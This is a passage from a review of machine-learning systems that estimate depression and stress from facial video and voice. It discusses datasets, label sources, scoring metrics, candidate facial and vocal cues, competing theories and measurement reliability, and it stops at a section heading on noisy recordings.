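# Detecting Depression and Stress from Face and Voice: Reliability in Noise, Explanations and Clinical Trust

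## What these systems do and how they are scored

Automatic depression assessment uses software to estimate, from a recording of a person's face, voice or words, whether that person is depressed and how severely. Related systems estimate stress. The idea rests on clinicians' long-standing observation that depressed people tend to speak more slowly, pause longer and show less positive expression, and it responds to a shortage of clinicians to interview everyone who might need it. Computer scientists have worked on it steadily since about 2012, and a series of public competitions, the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenges (AVEC), has supplied much of the shared data and many of the scoring rules. In *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers and found that the face was the most popular single channel, while researchers usually combined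 voice and words with it.

### From a recording to a score

A 20-minute interview filmed at 30 frames per second produces 36,000 images. A microphone that samples 16,000 times a second, a common rate in this field, produces 19.2 million numbers over the same period. Many systems work only with measurements that their developers extract from this raw data using software.

OpenFace, a widely used free toolkit, locates the face in each image and estimates head position, gaze direction and the intensity of 17 action units. An action unit (AU) is a coded movement of one facial muscle or muscle group; AU12, for instance, is the lip-corner pull of a smile. Seventeen intensities per image come to 612,000 numbers for the interview. For the voice, similar toolkits compute pitch, loudness and measures of voice quality over short stretches of sound. In *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, Ringeval, Cummins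 and colleagues (2019) used a standard set of 88 voice measures, computed over 4-second windows that start one second apart, which gives 1,197 windows for the 20-minute interview.

A model then has to turn all these rows into one answer. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), in *AVEC 2016*, trained a simple linear classifier on single frames, 30 a second for video and 100 a second for audio, and labelled an interview "depressed" if most of its frames were classified that way. Every training frame inherits the label of the person in it, so a moment in which a depressed participant laughs counts as an example of depression. Ringeval and colleagues instead used a recurrent neural network, a model that processes the windows in order, carries a memory forward and outputs a single number at the end. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures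 and Contexts?*, discarded most of the ordering by reducing each facial signal to 18 summary statistics, among them its mean, range, number of peaks and the variability of its frame-to-frame changes. This gave one row of 882 numbers per person. Such summaries are compact and suit small datasets, but they lose detail about how the interview unfolded. Guan and Yin (2026), in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, point out that averaging over frames cannot show whether a movement was brief, sustained or repeated.

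Every design ends with one prediction per person, which researchers compare with one label, the answer the model should have given. The 36,000 frames are repeated measurements of one person, with the same face, voice, room and camera. Guan and Yin warn that treating clips from one interview as independent labelled people exaggerates the sample size. A dataset of 100 such interviews has 3.6 million frames but only 100 people.

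### Four targets and their labels

Guan and Yin distinguish four targets that "depression" in a paper's title can refer to, and readers often confuse them.

Screening identifies people who may benefit from further assessment. The label is usually whether a person's questionnaire score reaches a cut-off, most often on the PHQ-8, a self-report form that asks how often each of eight problems has bothered them in the last two weeks. Answers are scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a maximum of 24 (*Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech*, 2024). A total of 10 or more normally counts as positive. The PHQ-9 adds a question on suicidal thoughts and has a maximum of 27.

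Severity estimation predicts the total score. On the PHQ-8, totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. Other datasets use the BDI-II, a self-report inventory that runs from 0 to 63, or the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates the patient. An error of six points is a quarter of the PHQ-8's range but less than a tenth of the BDI-II's.

State recognition concerns something temporary, such as acute stress, and the label is often the experimental condition. In one study that Guan and Yin describe, 58 people did 11 tasks, some meant to be stressful and some not; another recorded 25 office workers under interruptions and time pressure. Because the label records the condition and not the participant's response, someone who enjoys mental arithmetic is still labelled "stress" when it is used as a stressful task. Some stress research instead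 uses questionnaires such as the DASS-21, whose 21 items cover depression, anxiety and stress. Two papers on detecting stress may therefore be about a three-minute task in one case and ongoing symptoms in the other.

To diagnose a disorder, a clinician works through a structured interview, such as the SCID-5-CV, and weighs the duration of symptoms, impairment, medication, other illnesses and alternative explanations. A questionnaire total often agrees with the diagnosis, but it does not establish a disorder on its own.

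Questionnaire scores and diagnoses often disagreed in data that Sadeghi and colleagues published from a German trial. Of its 256 participants, half had a depressive disorder diagnosed by structured interview and half were healthy controls. Of the 128 controls, 31 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Of the 127 diagnosed people with a recorded score, 20 scored below 10. Only one control reached 10 on the PHQ-9, although the two forms share eight questions. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 remotely before they came to the laboratory, so the different day and setting may partly explain the gap. A label based on a questionnaire score therefore depends on which form the person completed and when.

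Most of the literature still trains on questionnaire scores. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes its task as predicting a label derived from screening rather than an independent diagnosis. Its annotators also scored the symptoms that came up in 189 interviews. Their totals correlated at 0.985 with the participants' own, and only six people would have crossed the cut-off. However, the annotators had the questionnaire answers as a reference, so this agreement is less reassuring than it seems. In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) doubted that self-report alone measures the disorder. They excluded from their review every study whose only labels came from self-administered forms, including those on the field's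 most popular benchmarks.

For someone choosing a system, the strict standard is right if the product claims to detect depressive disorder, but too strict if the product claims only to predict a questionnaire result. A model that reproduced PHQ-8 labels perfectly would also reproduce all the questionnaire's errors.

### Who was recorded, and who supplied the labels

*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the corpus whose interviews dominate the field. Participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. In the part known as DAIC-WOZ, a hidden person controls her, a setup called Wizard of Oz. DAIC-WOZ holds 189 interviews, which last between 7 and 33 minutes according to *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024). To protect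 the participants, the distributors release sound, transcripts and facial measurements but no video, so researchers cannot reanalyze the images with a better face tracker.

E-DAIC extends the collection to 275 people and 73 hours of interviews, about 16 minutes each. It has 163 people for training, 56 for development (the set on which researchers tune their choices) and 56 for testing. Ellie ran without human control in all the test interviews, while the other two sets include interviews with and without human control. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that the participants were adults in the United States, from the general population and from among veterans, who answered online advertisements and flyers and were not selected by diagnosis. E-DAIC therefore provides little direct evidence about patients in a psychiatric clinic. Severe scores are also rare, with only ten people reaching 20 or more.

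| Dataset | People | Recording | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 interviews, English | Virtual interviewer under human control | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | 275, English | Virtual interviewer, partly autonomous | PHQ-8 |
| AVEC 2014 | 84 in 150 sessions, German | Set questions and a fable read aloud | BDI-II |
| D-Vlog | 816 speakers, 961 videos, English | YouTube vlogs | Annotators who judged the content |
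| LMVD | 1,475 people, 1,823 videos | Vlogs from four platforms | Annotators who judged the content |
| MODMA | 24 patients, 29 controls, Mandarin | Interview, reading and picture description; no face video | Psychiatrists |
| German trial | 128 diagnosed, 128 controls | Smartphone-guided laboratory session | Structured interview |
| AdoDAS | 6,000 pupils | One reading and three open answers at school | DASS-21 |

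AVEC 2014 is the standard test for models that work on actual face video. Some people were recorded in several sessions, and Song and colleagues report that the same individuals appear in the training and test sets. A model can therefore score better by recognising people from its training data.

The vlog collections have far more people and more natural settings, but weaker labels. For D-Vlog, college students judged from a video's title and content whether the speaker was currently depressed, and no speaker filled in a questionnaire. The depression label therefore means that the speaker talked about depression in a way the annotators found convincing. It was given to 555 of the 961 videos, a much higher share than the rate of depression in any general population.

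Other corpora are small but have clinical labels. Psychiatrists provided the labels for MODMA and for Androids, a corpus of Italian speech. Neither includes face video, and their small size makes test results imprecise. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) had ten MODMA participants left for its final test after setting aside others for training and tuning. Five of the ten were depressed, so detecting one more or one fewer depressed person changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

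*AdoDAS* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest resource for stress here, a challenge with 6,000 children and adolescents from ten schools. Each pupil made four recordings, so there are 24,000 segments but only 6,000 sets of answers. The organisers counted every score above the normal range as positive, which made 12.9% of the pupils positive for stress, 21.6% for depression and 28.3% for anxiety.

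### Scoring a yes-or-no answer

One example is the AVEC 2016 baseline, the reference system that the organisers supplied. The rates that Valstar and colleagues report imply a test set of 47 people, 9 depressed and 38 not. Their video classifier flagged 15 people, 7 of whom were depressed.

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the system flags, here 7 of 9, or 78%. Specificity is the share of the others whom it does not flag, here 30 of 38, or 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are depressed, here 7 of 15, or 47%. It falls as the condition becomes rarer among the people tested. The audio classifier flagged 8 of the 9 depressed people but 30 people in all, so its specificity was 42% and its precision was 27%.

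The same arithmetic applies to a questionnaire. In the German trial, the PHQ-8 cut-off had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 76%, measured against the structured interview.

The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision in one number. With TP for depressed people correctly flagged, FP for false alarms and FN for missed cases,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The video classifier reaches an F1 of 14 / (14 + 8 + 2) = 0.58 for the depressed group, and the audio classifier reaches 0.41. F1 can also be computed for the "not depressed" group. Some papers report F1 for the depressed group alone. Others report macro F1, the plain average over the two groups, or weighted F1, which averages them in proportion to group size, so the larger group counts more. The same predictions can yield three very different figures, so a paper that reports "F1" without saying which kind leaves out essential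 information.

The labels distributed with E-DAIC put 209 people in the "not depressed" group and 66 in the "depressed" group. A program that ignored the recording and always answered "not depressed" would be right for 209 of 275 people, an accuracy of 76%. Its F1 would be 418 / (418 + 66) = 0.86 for the "not depressed" group and zero for the "depressed" group, giving a weighted average of 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. A published weighted F1 of 0.66 on data with this balance could therefore come from a system that never identifies anyone as depressed.

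The labels also need checking. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (Hassan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 E-DAIC participants who are labelled negative although their PHQ-8 scores are at or above the cut-off. The score table of Sadeghi and colleagues contains the same 20 cases. Relabelling them as positive gives 189 negative and 86 positive participants, which lowers the score for labelling everyone negative.

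| Always answering "not depressed" on E-DAIC | Distributed labels (209 / 66) | Labels from the scores (189 / 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 69% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1, depressed group | 0 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Reporting F1 for the depressed group alone closes this loophole, but a program that always answers "depressed" still gets 0.39 on the distributed labels. On AdoDAS, calling every pupil positive for depression, anxiety and stress would give a mean F1 of about 0.34. The organisers' audio-only baseline did only slightly better, at 0.40, while their audio-visual baseline reached 0.46 and the winning team 0.59.

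All these measures depend on a threshold. Most models output a number between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the cutoff above which a person counts as depressed. A lower cutoff catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person receives a higher number than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. Systems can rank differently on AUC and F1. Luo and colleagues ranked teams by F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which they say was not clinically chosen. The winner had an AUC of 0.77, and the runner-up, with a marginally lower F1, had 0.80. A clinic that can set its own threshold might well prefer the runner-up. Neither AUC nor F1 measures calibration, which is whether, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk are in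 fact depressed.

### Scoring a severity estimate

When a system predicts a questionnaire total, the simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in points between prediction and label. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance, so large misses weigh more. Both are easier to interpret next to the error from a prediction that uses no recordings. On the AVEC 2016 training and development data, the average PHQ-8 total was 6.67, and Valstar and colleagues calculated that predicting this average for everybody gives an MAE of 4.74. Their audio-visual baseline had a larger MAE, 5.52 on the development set and 5.66 on the test set, though the groups of people are not identical.

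A constant does well because most participants have low scores and cluster near the average. To penalise this, Ringeval and colleagues ranked the 2019 entries by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For predictions p and true scores t,

CCC = 2 · cov(p, t) / (var(p) + var(t) + (mean(p) − mean(t))²),

where cov is the covariance, the degree to which the two rise and fall together, and var the variance, the spread of each. The value is 1 for perfect agreement. A constant prediction has no covariance with anything and scores 0. Ordinary correlation ignores systematic offsets, and CCC does not: if a model ordered everyone perfectly but placed each person five points too high, its correlation would be 1, while its CCC, with a spread like that of the 2016 data, would be about 0.73.

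A model can improve on MAE or RMSE while getting worse on CCC. In the 2019 baselines on E-DAIC, the best purely visual model had an RMSE of 8.01 and a CCC of 0.120. Averaging the predictions of all the audio and visual models lowered the RMSE to 6.37 but also lowered the CCC to 0.111. Guan and Yin note that predictions that shrink toward the mean can produce this pattern, reducing the average error without better distinguishing who is more depressed than whom.

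## Which facial and vocal changes go with depression and stress

A model's predictions may cluster around the average because the model is poor or because the recordings hold little information about how depressed each person is. Looking at the cues one at a time helps to separate these possibilities. A cue is a measurable feature of the face or voice, such as pause length or smile intensity, that may vary with a mental state. Some researchers compare depressed people with healthy controls, but the two groups often also differ in income, smoking and medication. Others follow the same patients as their symptoms rise and fall, which gives stronger evidence because each patient's habitual face and voice stay the same.

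### The voice

The evidence is most consistent for speech timing. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a 2026 review that covers 56 studies of depression, most often found slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses, a softer voice, lower or less variable pitch, and fewer words. *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression* (Briganti and Lechien, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and also found lower pitch and slower speech. It judged six of them to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers chose patients and validated their models.

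Speech can slow because people pause longer or form words more slowly, and articulation rate measures only the second. In *Multimodal digital assessment of depression with actigraphy and app*, researchers in Hong Kong analysed speech from 54 patients and 41 controls. The patients articulated more slowly (p < 0.001), and their pauses varied more in length (p = 0.046). Patients in remission also articulated more slowly than controls. Slow articulation may therefore outlast an episode, or it may reflect something else that separates patients from controls. Either way, a system that relied on it could keep flagging people who have recovered.

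Speech timing also changes with mood within the same person. In *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, researchers followed patients through sleep deprivation therapy, in which staying awake for much of a night can briefly lift mood. Patients spoke faster and paused for less time when they felt better. They also varied their pitch less, although depressed speech is usually described as flat, so it remains unsettled whether pitch variability rises or falls with depression.

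Pitch cues may also depend on language. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so a speaker's mood can alter it less. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, argue that pitch cues from English are therefore likely to fail in Mandarin. Slower speech is a more consistent sign across languages, at least among European ones. They cite work linking it to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch.

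Loudness is harder to judge. Most evidence points to a softer voice, but Briganti and Lechien found that researchers who analysed loudness did not consistently report figures for it. Recorded loudness also depends on the speaker's distance from the microphone.

The link between depression and how much people speak can depend on the topic. Tao and colleagues describe a study of 118 people in which those with higher depression scores used more words when telling positive or negative stories, but not neutral ones. A system that treated using few words as a sign of depression would have misjudged them.

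Many systems also use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. In one Japanese sample, a single coefficient reached an AUC of 0.88. However, the review of 56 studies found no consistent direction of change in MFCCs, so a clinician cannot check them against what a patient sounds like. MFCCs can also reflect who is speaking. The same review describes work by Vilenchik and colleagues, who found that the main differences between their recordings came from speakers' sex and identity, not depression. Their voice-only model did slightly better than the baseline on an unselected clinical sample. It improved substantially only when they limited the sample to people at the extremes of a distress scale, but a clinic also has to assess the people in the middle.

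### The face, head and eyes

The best-known evidence on the face comes from Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2014), in *Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression*. They filmed depressed patients in clinical interviews over the course of treatment and coded facial movements by hand and with software. When symptoms were severe, patients moved their heads less and more slowly. They also smiled less (AU12), pulled down their lip corners less (AU15), and tightened the corners of their mouths more (AU14), a movement observers often read as contempt.

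The fall in AU15 contradicts the popular image of a depressed face, in which the mouth turns down. Guan and Yin take it as a reason not to treat any fixed list of movements as the face of depression. They also point out that the difference in AU12, the smiling movement, was significant in the manual coding but not in the software's measurements. Girard and colleagues describe the software as finding the same pattern as the human coders. That may be true of the direction of the difference, but this study's evidence on smiling comes mainly from the manual coding.

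AU14 is hard to code, even for people. In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, two certified coders reached acceptable agreement on every movement that both had recorded as present except AU14, which they had to settle by discussion.

The Hong Kong researchers also measured facial movements in 54 patients and 42 controls. Patients showed AU12 less of the time (p = 0.007) and AU4, which lowers the brow, more of the time (p = 0.023). In patients whose depression had remitted, brow lowering was back at the controls' level, so it appears to follow the current episode, unlike articulation rate.

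*Capturing omega sign in the clinical assessment of depression by deep learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample for the omega sign, a furrow between the eyebrows that Charles Darwin described in 1872 as an expression of grief and anxiety. The study's model found the furrow in the relaxed faces of 24.3% of 230 patients and 16.0% of 188 controls, so a test for depression based on it would miss about three in four patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and other differences, the odds ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 3.44). That corresponds to roughly a third of a standard deviation, and the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

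During filmed interviews, furrows appeared or deepened in 9.3% of the patients' frames and 7.9% of the controls' (p = 0.88). More frequent furrowing was weakly associated with moderate to severe depression. Anxiety had a stronger link to furrows. Of the 22 photographed patients who also had generalised anxiety disorder, 45.5% had the resting furrow, against 19.5% of the patients without the disorder. Patients with the furrow were also eight years older on average than those without it. A camera that looks for furrows may therefore be detecting anxiety or ageing skin.

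The movements that matter can depend on what the person is doing. In *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony*, people with melancholic depression, a form marked by a pervasive loss of pleasure, and people with non-melancholic depression watched a film of a stand-up comedian. The melancholic group showed less activity in six action units, including AU12 and AU14. In the interviews that Girard and colleagues filmed, AU14 increased with severity. The comparisons differ, since everyone in the comedy study was depressed, but AU14 probably means something different in a laughing face than in a silent one.

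Findings on head movement agree more closely. Gahalawat, Bilalpur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Validity of Head Motion Patterns as Generalisable Depression Biomarkers*, cite earlier studies in which depressed people held their heads lower, nodded less and kept still for longer. For their own model, they cut the first five minutes of each video into five-second segments and learned 16 typical head movements from healthy or mildly affected people. They then measured how badly those movements reproduced each person's motion. Using only these measurements, the model had a mean absolute error of 5.68 on a German test set labelled with BDI scores, close to the best methods that use the whole face. Other models have done less well. *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression* reports that earlier models using only head motion were at most 65% accurate.

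There is less evidence on gaze. The review *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* lists fewer rapid eye movements and longer fixations among the signs of depression. It also lists both reduced eyebrow movement and more frowning, which are hard to combine into one rule. *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning* reports less smiling and more neutral expressions in depressed patients, and treats reduced gaze engagement as part of the same loss of positive feeling.

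These reviews mostly report the direction of a change, not its size. In *Facial expression to emotional stimuli in non-psychotic disorders*, Davies, Wolz and colleagues (2016) examined 39 studies of how faces respond to emotional pictures and films. They found altered expression in every disorder covered except anxiety disorders. In depression, the reduction was mainly in positive expressions.

*Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates how strongly depressive symptoms are related to the ability to turn one's emotional expression up or down as the situation requires. Across nine studies with 3,622 people, the correlation was −0.14, so the two share about 2% of their variance. A new study's correlation would probably fall between −0.47 and 0.23, a range that includes no relation and even a reversed one. The studies did not measure this ability with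 cameras, so the correlation is only a rough guide to how strongly a facial cue might be related to depression.

### Why the cues might change

Some depressed patients show a general slowing that clinicians call psychomotor retardation. It would explain slow articulation, long pauses and still heads, and it should appear whether the person is alone or with others and whatever the topic. It does not easily explain movements that become more frequent, such as the lowered brow in Hong Kong or AU14 in the interviews.

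Another explanation is that depressed people respond less to emotional events, especially pleasant ones. The 39 studies that Davies and colleagues reviewed fit this explanation, as does the muted reaction to the comedian. If it is right, depression should be easiest to detect when a person talks about something happy. One team that Tao and colleagues cite reached its best accuracy, 87.5%, on positive topics. Another team argued that negative topics work better because people who ruminate get caught up in them and pause more.

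Tao and colleagues tested positive, negative and neutral topics on 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them patients. Positive and negative topics worked about equally well, and both worked better than neutral ones. They concluded that the strength of an emotion matters more than whether it is pleasant. With only 52 speakers, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference between positive and negative topics.

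Girard and colleagues favour a social withdrawal explanation, in which depressed people use their faces to keep others at a distance, so friendly signals become rarer and unfriendly ones more common. They class AU15 as a friendly signal, which would explain why it fell along with smiling.

Some of the best support for withdrawal comes from body movement. In *Dynamics of following and leading*, researchers filmed 114 diagnostic interviews and measured how often patient and clinician moved in step. More depressed patients initiated this synchrony less often, but depression was not related to how often the clinician initiated it. The result held after controlling for medication and overall movement. If slowing were the whole explanation, controlling for overall movement should have removed most of the effect.

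Withdrawal explains the comedy result less well, because someone watching a film has nobody to keep at a distance. Filming the same patients alone and in conversation would test this directly. The accounts are compatible, and patients may differ in how much slowing, blunting and withdrawal they show. The recording task therefore matters when choosing a system. Reading a passage aloud to a phone can reveal slowing, but it may miss blunting and withdrawal because it gives the patient little to smile at and nobody to withdraw from.

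### Do faces reveal emotions?

Some products measure movement and also report an emotion, such as sadness. Scientists dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. The traditional view, basic emotions theory, is that facial expressions signal inner states and look much the same in all humans. *Manipulating facial musculature with functional electrical stimulation as an intervention*, a proposal for treating depression, treats the existence of at least six universal expressions as settled.

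Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenged that position in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence. They asked whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected face, whether that face occurs only with that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer how a person feels from facial movements alone.

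Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They agreed that six emotions with six matching faces is too crude a scheme. They argued that people use face, voice and posture together to express a much larger set of emotions that blend into one another, so a richer description would recover more of the signal. Cowen and colleagues later analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. This is evidence that expressions are linked to situations, but it does not establish what any one person feels.

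Other researchers doubt that facial expressions mainly convey emotion. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* (Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller, 2024) draws on the behavioural ecology view, which treats expressions as social tools that convey intentions. On this view, a patient who smiles less may be showing less interest in the conversation, whatever the patient feels.

A system that predicts a PHQ-8 score directly from AU12 intensity, without labelling an emotion, needs only a statistical link between the movement and the score, so Barrett's argument does not refute it. The same questions still apply to that link, including how often depressed people show the movement, how often other people show it, and whether the link holds in other settings. A system that first labels each frame "happy" or "sad" also relies on the disputed inference from facial movement to emotion.

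The dispute also affects how a clinician should read an explanation. "Low AU12" means that the person smiled little in this recording. *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms* reports that, among people at high risk of psychosis, those who showed more happy expressions tended to have worse problems with motivation and pleasure. The link was modest and not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if smiling less meant worse symptoms.

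### Other causes of the same cues

Psychosis produces many of the same changes. Pooled across studies, people with schizophrenia vary their pitch about half a standard deviation less than healthy people, and the differences in speech rate and pauses are larger. Kristensen, Ebdrup and colleagues (2026), in *Subtle impairments of facial emotion expressions*, used action units from 45-second videos to separate 108 people at very high risk of psychosis from 65 controls. Their model classified 63% of people correctly, but labelling everyone "at risk" would have classified 62% correctly. The model's AUC of 0.61 suggests that the face held a little information about risk. More than half of the at-risk group also had a mood disorder, so it is unclear which condition the model was detecting.

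Parkinson's disease makes the face still and the voice soft and monotonous. According to the electrical stimulation proposal, the face is affected partly because the disease damages structures deep in the brain that spontaneous expressions depend on, while deliberate expressions are controlled through the motor cortex. Patients can therefore often smile on request but smile less spontaneously. A system that treats stillness as a sign of depression is likely to flag these patients whether or not they are depressed.

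Medication has a smaller and less certain effect. In the Hong Kong data, articulation rate seemed to vary with the use of anti-anxiety drugs (p = 0.046), but patients who did not take them still articulated more slowly than controls. The researchers found no link between medication and the facial differences. Medication therefore does not explain the average difference between the groups, though it could still shift an individual patient's score.

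Fatigue and time of day also affect the voice. *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples* describes an experiment by Pierce and colleagues in which 45 healthy women recorded themselves three times a day for a week. Their voices changed significantly over the day but not over the week, and sounded worse in the morning. In the sleep deprivation study, faster speech went with feeling more energetic, so a tired person who is not depressed may sound depressed.

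Personality and culture add to the overlap. Kavanagh and colleagues found that more facially expressive people were more agreeable, extraverted and neurotic, and that a person's expressivity changed little between situations and conversation partners. A still face may therefore be a person's usual expression rather than a sign of depression or stress. Gahalawat and colleagues note that the symptoms of depression differ between cultures and ethnic groups, so a cue that indicates depression in one population may not do so in another.

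### How stable the measurements are

Test-retest reliability is how closely two measurements of the same person agree. Researchers often express it as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means that everyone gets the same result both times and a value near 0 means that the first measurement barely helps predict the second. Common rules of thumb treat 0.5 as moderate and 0.75 as good.

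*Validating Biobehavioral Technologies for Use in Clinical Psychiatry* (Cohen, Cox and colleagues, 2021) measured nine voice features in 124 psychiatric patients, who made repeated recordings on a phone. Some were also interviewed. Nearly every feature had an intraclass correlation (ICC) well below 0.40 across all recordings, but most exceeded 0.80 when the first five minutes of an interview were compared with the last five. Much of the instability therefore came from differences between days, tasks and settings.

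In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, only pitch reached 0.75 from one sample. *Voice biomarkers in middle and later adulthood as predictors of cognitive changes*, *Atypical Social Attention and Emotional Face Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, and Kavanagh and colleagues' analysis of video calls provide figures for other voice features, gaze and facial expressivity.

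| Cue | People and interval | Reliability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine voice features | Psychiatric patients, all recordings | Nearly all well below 0.40 | Cohen and colleagues |
| The same nine features | Start and end of one interview | Most above 0.80 | Cohen and colleagues |
| Speech features | Healthy adults, test and retest | −0.06 to 0.97 | *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics* |
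| Pitch | 79 recordings, two story recalls | 0.78 | *Voice biomarkers in middle and later adulthood* |
| Voice breaks | 79 recordings, two story recalls | 0.20 | *Voice biomarkers in middle and later adulthood* |
| Share of time looking at the eyes | Autistic participants, two sessions | 0.66 | *Atypical Social Attention* |
| Number of fixations on the eyes | Autistic participants, two sessions | 0.39 | *Atypical Social Attention* |
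| Facial expressivity | Video calls four months or more apart | 0.55 and 0.36 | Kavanagh and colleagues |

Low reliability weakens any relation between a cue and a questionnaire. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the cue × reliability of the questionnaire).

Suppose a person's typical pause length has a true correlation of 0.5 with the severity of depression, and the reliability is 0.6 for the pause measurement and 0.85 for the questionnaire. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.85), or about 0.36, and the share of variance that pause length explains falls from 25% to 13%. With these reliabilities, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.71 even if the true correlation were 1.

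The questionnaire's reliability may be lower than 0.85. Cohen and colleagues cite 0.84 for the Beck Depression Inventory, but that is its internal consistency, or how well its questions agree with one another. Its test-retest reliability is 0.69, which would lower the observed correlation to 0.32. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.85 but the cue's were 0.3, as for many phone recordings, the correlation would be 0.25.

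Averaging several recordings makes measurements more reliable. If one recording has a reliability of 0.3 and the recordings' errors are independent, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.68, and an observed correlation of 0.25 rises to 0.38. When Cohen and colleagues averaged recordings over two weeks, every feature reached at least moderate stability. A system that analyzes only one three-minute clip doesn't get this benefit.

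A voice feature can be reliable without being useful for detecting mood. Pitch, for example, is among the most stable features largely because it reflects a speaker's sex and anatomy, which have little to do with mood. Low stability can reflect real changes in mood from hour to hour rather than measurement error. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue for matching the timescale of the recording to that of the label. They trained a model to detect thoughts of self-harm that patients had reported at the time of a phone recording. Its balanced accuracy was 83% on phone recordings and 48% on recordings from clinical interviews.

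### Stress in the laboratory and in daily life

Researchers usually induce stress. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a common laboratory method, participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Other researchers use time pressure or record people while they drive.

Giannakakis and colleagues, who ran the 58-person experiment mentioned earlier, used action units to tell stressful tasks from neutral ones. They selected the most useful units, then traced which of them influenced the model's output. Guan and Yin caution that speech and the demands of the task also affect facial movement. A model that compares a person speaking under pressure with the same person sitting quietly may learn to detect talking rather than stress.

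UBFC-Phys, a public dataset for stress recognition, combines facial video with pulse and skin-conductance readings. Xu and colleagues used it to train a model that estimates the pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. The model reached 94.33% accuracy in recognising stress and 83.83% in recognising its level. According to Guan and Yin, it is unclear whether the same people appear in both the training and test data. If they do, the figures may be inflated, as on AVEC 2014.

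Engert and colleagues filmed 15 men with thermal cameras and found that facial temperature, especially around the nose, changed in response to stress. However, it did not reliably distinguish the anticipation of stress from the stress itself or from recovery.

Studies usually find that voice pitch rises under acute stress, as the muscles around the larynx tighten. Depression more often lowers pitch, so the two effects could partly cancel in someone who is depressed and nervous about the interview. The AdoDAS school recordings can't show whether this happens, because their stress label comes from a questionnaire about the past week.

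In a laboratory, the researcher knows when the stress begins, has a resting recording of the same person, and gives everyone the same task. Detecting stress with an office camera or a phone app lacks these advantages. In *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use*, Rupp, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note that earlier systems reached accuracies of up to 88.32%, mostly with induced stress. They instead studied 69 people who already felt stressed in their daily lives. Over a four-day training programme, participants acted out emotions in response to statements on a phone while a camera filmed them, and two models estimated their scores on the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40.

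The models' average error was about 4.1 points, which Rupp and colleagues consider promising. But they had admitted only people who scored 19 or more. If the scores had been spread evenly between 19 and 40, guessing the midpoint for everyone would have given an average error of 5.25. Real scores usually cluster, which would make that guess more accurate. The models also used 750 features for 69 people, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns. Participants posed their expressions on instruction, so the result concerns how stressed people act out emotions, which may differ from how they look while they work.

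## Measuring the voice in noisy recordings

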